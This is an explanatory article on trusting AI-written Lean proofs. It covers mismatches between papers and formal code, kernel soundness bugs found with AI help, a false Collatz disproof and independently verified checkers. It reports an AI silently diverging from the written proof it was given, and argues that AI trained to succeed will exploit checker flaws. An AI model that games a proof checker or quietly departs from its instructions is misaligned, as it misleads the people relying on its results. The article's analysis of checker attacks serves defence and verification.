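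Even with tactics such as `grind` available, AI-written proofs have become very long. At PLDI he cited an estimate that Fermat's Last Theorem would need more than a million lines on top of Mathlib. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI-written version took 13 million. If AI keeps getting cheaper, people may put up with long proofs, and strong tactics would then matter less than he expects. Long proofs still take time to check and repair, though.

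His other reason is that people have to read the theorem statements and confirm that they match what was meant, which he calls "the human contract". He rejects having an AI translate the statement into English instead, because the translation could be wrong where a mistake matters most. Someone claiming a major result might also want to mislead, so readers should inspect the formal statement itself.

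Even a readable statement can mislead. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because n = n + 0. But the Mathlib function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so an AI that uses it gets n = 0, and Lean accepts theorems about a number the textbook failed to define. A reader who didn't know this convention wouldn't notice the problem.

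In the Lobsters forum thread *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, one commenter described a cruder version of the problem, in which AI-written specifications define "valid" as "P or Q" and then check that something with neither P nor Q is not valid. This check only restates the definition. The commenter had seen people avoid this mistake only if they already knew the specification language.

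### The Navier–Stokes mismatches

OpenAI provided a much larger test on 8 September 2026, when it announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI also released a formal proof in Lean. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists the result among formalised theorems as "forced blowup", meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid. Headlines can easily drop that condition, which illustrates why de Moura wants people to read the formal statement.

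Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written paper with the Lean code and found that the two differ in places. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires m + 5. The paper sums terms that shrink like the third power of the frequency, while the Lean proof uses the fourth power, which requires the extra derivative.

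The other mismatch is in a bound on a pressure term, which is part of an argument that two solutions must be equal. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on the gradient of that difference. The Lean proof uses a different method that avoids a theorem the paper cites.

Such differences arise because the AI's task is to produce a proof that Lean accepts, whether or not it follows the text. Bastounis and colleagues, for example, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean proof. Lean accepted the result, though the written proof was still wrong.

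The researchers do not say that OpenAI's paper contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Both mismatches are in intermediate steps, so de Moura's advice still holds, and someone who reads the final formal statement and trusts the checker can believe the theorem. But his remark about not having to trust the author applies only to the Lean proof. A mathematician who wants to learn the argument from the paper, or reuse one of its lemmas, still has to check the written version. Bastounis and colleagues found comparing the paper with the Lean code "delicate and highly time consuming", and also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies.

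They also prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. This result concerns the hardest cases and leaves open how often AI translates ordinary texts correctly. Their practical evidence is more worrying. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems checking most of the translations. Lean users soon found serious faults. One reader looked through a book in which 56% of the target statements were supposedly done and could not find any that were accurate.

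Catching those errors took experts, who read the statements as de Moura recommends, and the amount of material to check keeps growing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) covers OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to the post, readers should run certain tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it, but in many cases nobody had yet done so systematically.

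### Whether verified parts compose

De Moura also argues that many bugs in today's large systems arise where components meet, and that testing two components separately does not reveal whether they work together. But if each has a proof against a shared specification, he writes, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction".

A commenter in regulator's thread objected that one of the most common ways verified code fails in production is when two components each satisfy their own specification but together break a property of the whole system. Suppose two phone lines each forward every call to the number their owner chose, and each owner chose the other line. Both lines work as specified, but no call gets through.

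Another reader replied that de Moura had written "shared specification", which might mean a specification of the whole system. The claim is right on that reading, but someone still has to state the system-wide property and prove that the component specifications imply it. For the phone lines, that proof would fail and reveal the loop. The essay skips this step, though one of its examples includes it. Veil, a verifier built on Lean, separately proved a property of a whole system, that all the computers running a protocol called Rabia reach agreement, however many there are.

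### The Olympiad claim

De Moura wrote in the February 28 essay that every major AI system with a medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad used Lean, to show that AI developers have already chosen it. The claim about the Olympiad is false, because in July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a gold-level score from a model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean.

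A month after the essay, he narrowed the claim in his Minnesota slides to systems that solved Olympiad problems "with formal proofs", although the heading was still "Every AI System Used Lean". He kept the qualification at Stanford and in Washington. He names three such systems: Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver level in 2024, Harmonic's Aristotle, which reached gold in 2025, and ByteDance's SEED Prover, which reached silver in 2025.

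The narrower claim is good evidence that Lean leads other proof assistants among AI developers, but not that AI needs a proof assistant to do mathematics at this level. The models that worked in ordinary language still needed people to grade their proofs, and grading becomes harder as AI produces more proofs.

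## The 2026 bugs in Lean's proof checker and his response

On 16 March 2026, in his essay *Who Watches the Provers?*, de Moura warned that AI would find bugs in Lean's kernel. He advised users to export their proofs and run independent checkers on them. As evidence he cited Tristan Stérin, who had used Claude to search for bugs in Lean's kernel, Lean's other checkers and Rocq, another proof assistant. Sixteen days earlier, de Moura had written that "a proof cannot be gamed", a claim that depends on a sound kernel.

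Exporting means writing the finished proofs to a file that another program can read. Lean users can write metaprograms, which build proofs and run inside Lean. A malicious metaprogram can tamper with the kernel when both run in the same process. Rechecking the file in a separate process removes that danger. If a separately written kernel does the rechecking, it probably has different bugs. By May, de Moura's slides listed several independent kernels, and he argued that disagreement between them "exposes bugs that neither would catch alone".

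### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 22 July the Lean developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) plays down the danger, because only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to pass off a bad proof. Anyone who rechecked exported proofs was safe from the bug.

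The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI assistance, that had no gaps and passed the kernel.

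On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip in April, reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Any statement follows from False, so the bug could have been used to "prove" anything. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after his report and released it the same day.

The missing check concerned types defined in terms of themselves, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by building an extra type, but it dropped some parts of the definition in the process and never checked them. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The part of Lean that reads ordinary source code did make the check, so only a metaprogram could exploit the bug.

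Rechecking an exported copy with the official kernel would not have helped, since that kernel had the bug. Kumar's file also passed nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did make the check that the official kernel lacked, but Kumar had used a week-old version that omitted a different check. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and its fix came a week before Gopinathan's report. The false proof passed both checkers because the official kernel did not check its bad step and the old nanoda failed to reject it.

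According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested another explanation, that models had just become strong enough to find such bugs.

Another checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported the relevant code from it. A second checker offers little extra protection against mistakes in code ported from the first.

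### Paulson's objection

The case prompted a wider criticism from Lawrence Paulson, the creator of the rival proof assistant Isabelle. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published on 30 July, Paulson (2026) argued that stored proofs are a burden with no proven benefit. Isabelle uses a half-century-old design in which only the kernel's functions can create a value of the type "theorem". Each function applies a rule of logic, so a user's program cannot produce a theorem any other way, and the system does not need to keep the proof. Lean keeps it, partly so that other programs can check it. Paulson did not know of "a single instance" in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed, and nanoda had just failed too.

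Paulson also thinks Lean's kernel does too much. Set theory and simpler type theories start from a few principles, and their users construct recursive types and functions from them. The work is tedious, but a mistake in it cannot make the logic inconsistent. Lean instead builds such types into the kernel, which is where the July bug was. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to people who care most about soundness.

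De Moura's postmortem, which appeared two days later, does not mention Paulson but contains a partial answer. The false proof had needed two distinct bugs in two programs, so de Moura concluded that independent checking still works if users keep both programs up to date. Daniel Selsam, a former collaborator now at OpenAI, had also searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. He found further mistakes, all of which nanoda caught, and they led to six fixes.

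The six fixes are weaker evidence than they seem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists two as not known to affect soundness. Three more were for bugs that posed no risk to people who used comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, which rechecks an exported file. Only one was for a soundness bug that survived export, which users needed a different kernel to catch.

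One case is still enough to answer Paulson's factual claim. But it came from researchers deliberately attacking the kernel, and nanoda hasn't kept an ordinary user from accepting a false theorem in any of the cases de Moura describes. The postmortem also doesn't answer Paulson's complaint about the size of the kernel.

Some Lean users instead proposed restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could write such an attack. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can get a bad proof to the kernel by other routes. The kernel has to reject it without relying on any other part of Lean.

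### More bugs in August

Selsam kept looking for bugs with OpenAI's internal models and reported three more ways to get a false proof accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records the fixes, which came out on 21 August. Three days later, de Moura published a second postmortem, on the "bug hunt".

One of the three bugs was a subtle error in how the kernel stored the results of equality checks. The kernel constantly has to check whether two expressions are equal, and Lean's test sometimes misses equalities. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored successful results in groups, which put A, B and C together. Its result for A and C therefore depended on which checks it had already run. No single result was wrong, but an attacker could use the change in result to make two parts of a definition disagree.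 The kernel now stores each pair separately.

The table compares five faults that could lead the official kernel to accept a false proof.

| Fault | Release with the fix | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing type check (the Collatz case) | 4.32.2, 28 July | Did not have this bug, but a separate bug fooled an older version | Had the same bug |
| Failure to recognise some propositions | 4.33.0, 10 August | Caught it | Not reported |
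| Stored answers about equality | 4.33.1, 21 August | Caught both attacks | Not reported |
| Faulty test of whether a term is a proposition | 4.33.1, 21 August | Accepted the false proof | Thought to be unaffected |
| Overflowing counter in Lean's runtime | 4.33.1, 21 August | Unaffected, since it does not use that runtime | Written in Lean, so it uses the same runtime |

An up-to-date nanoda would have stopped four of the five. The fifth was a single false proof that both programs accepted, even with nanoda up to date. The results support de Moura's advice to use independent checkers, but suggest using more than one.

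All three August attacks needed deliberately crafted input. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) therefore treats them as a danger to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not to those who compile only their own code. But de Moura had argued at Stanford that AI trained to succeed will exploit any flaw, which would make AI an untrusted source. Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. AI is clearly good at finding these bugs, though, and a dishonest person could ask it to exploit them.

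Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's blue check marks next to a nonsensical proof. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security firm had come across a fault in how Lean extracts substrings. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

### The verified kernels

Adding more checkers reduces the risk of a shared bug but does not prove that any one of them is sound. On 15 October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean 4.35.0 included con-leche, a checker with a proof of its own soundness. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

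Breitner had begun on 30 July, while on leave. Carneiro had been working for years on a still unfinished proof that lean4lean is sound, and Breitner wanted something sooner. He first asked Claude for a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory, where every type stands for a set and its values are members of that set. If the checker decides that 3 is a natural number, it must also prove that the set standing for 3 belongs to the set standing for the natural numbers. This version could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra work for every step made it too slow.

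Con-leche avoids that burden with one general proof. It shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there are sets that fit all of them. The proposition False corresponds to the empty set, because it has no proofs. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

The argument assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture and spent years formalising the proof, gives mathematicians a reason to accept the assumption by citing a 1997 paper by B. Werner. Werner translated standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translated a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite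 sets. A contradiction in that type theory would therefore mean a contradiction in the extended set theory. Werner's result does not cover every detail of Lean's logic, so con-leche's proof follows a model that Carneiro made for Lean.

Trusting con-leche is also somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checks the proof that con-leche is sound. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. This seems unlikely to have happened by accident, because the August attacks all needed specially built input. People can also recheck the proof with nanoda.

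The proof covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler and runtime that turn it into a running program. The overflowing counter was this kind of problem. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The result, con-ron, depends on Rust's compiler and runtime instead of Lean's. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both have the same bug, so a proof that passes both con-leche and con-ron is well protected against such errors. But con-ron would share any mistake in the model of Lean's logic that con-leche's proof relies on.

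Users run the new checkers with the command `lake check`. By default, it exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with only the official kernel. This protects against a metaprogram that tampers with the kernel, but it would have passed the Collatz file before the July fix. Only the `--paranoid` option adds nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. People who receive AI-written proofs from strangers need this option.

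Paulson's worry about the burden of stored proofs matters less for a library the size of Mathlib. Con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks Mathlib's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds on eight threads. At that rate a billion lines would take about eleven hours, and de Moura reports that Lean users are already proposing libraries of that size. Hales mentions a project whose founder, Jared Lichtman, asks people to imagine a trillion lines. De Moura accepts that the current method cannot handle such projects. He wants a more compact export format and checkers that recheck only what has changed.

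The Lean developers have also begun to address Paulson's other complaint. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the logic that the kernel implements, and Breitner updates con-leche and its proof to match. Lean-inductive-models, a tool from Breitner's abandoned first checker, constructs any of Lean's recursive types from five basic ones and proves that the construction obeys the expected rules. This is close to the laborious method that Paulson recommends. The tool caught both attacks on the stored answers about equality, but it is an additional check, and Lean's kernel still includes these types.

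In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. Breitner recalls that people rushed to check the proof and used con-leche to do it. Con-leche had its own soundness proof, which had not existed when Kumar published his false disproof in July.

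### Judging AI-written Lean code

In November Xena set out questions to ask before trusting AI-written Lean code. The first, which de Moura had also raised in February, is whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

The post gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

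Some statements are also very long. Axiom Math's AI agents formalised the classification of finite simple groups in October, and stating that theorem in Lean takes about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, mostly not in Mathlib. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't make the theorem false, but weaker evidence that they don't make it too easy to prove.

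A simpler problem with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts is that some of the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. According to the post, this is true for about 38 of the 290 theorems that come with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, and the post's author has the impression that it published before some of the Lean proofs were complete. Still, readers who see that a paper "comes with Lean code" can easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

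The next step is to check whether the code compiles, which can be hard. Anthropic asked the author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author put the code in a sandbox, since unknown code could delete files, and soon ran out of memory. Compiling it took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic lent. Few mathematicians have access to such a machine, so most will have to rely on someone else's check for the largest proofs.

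Xena's author sees no reason to expect OpenAI's Lean proofs to fail the tests that people have yet to run. The three papers OpenAI had withdrawn by 12 November all came without Lean code. This is encouraging, but a sign error caused all three withdrawals, so they are weak evidence of how reliable the other papers are.
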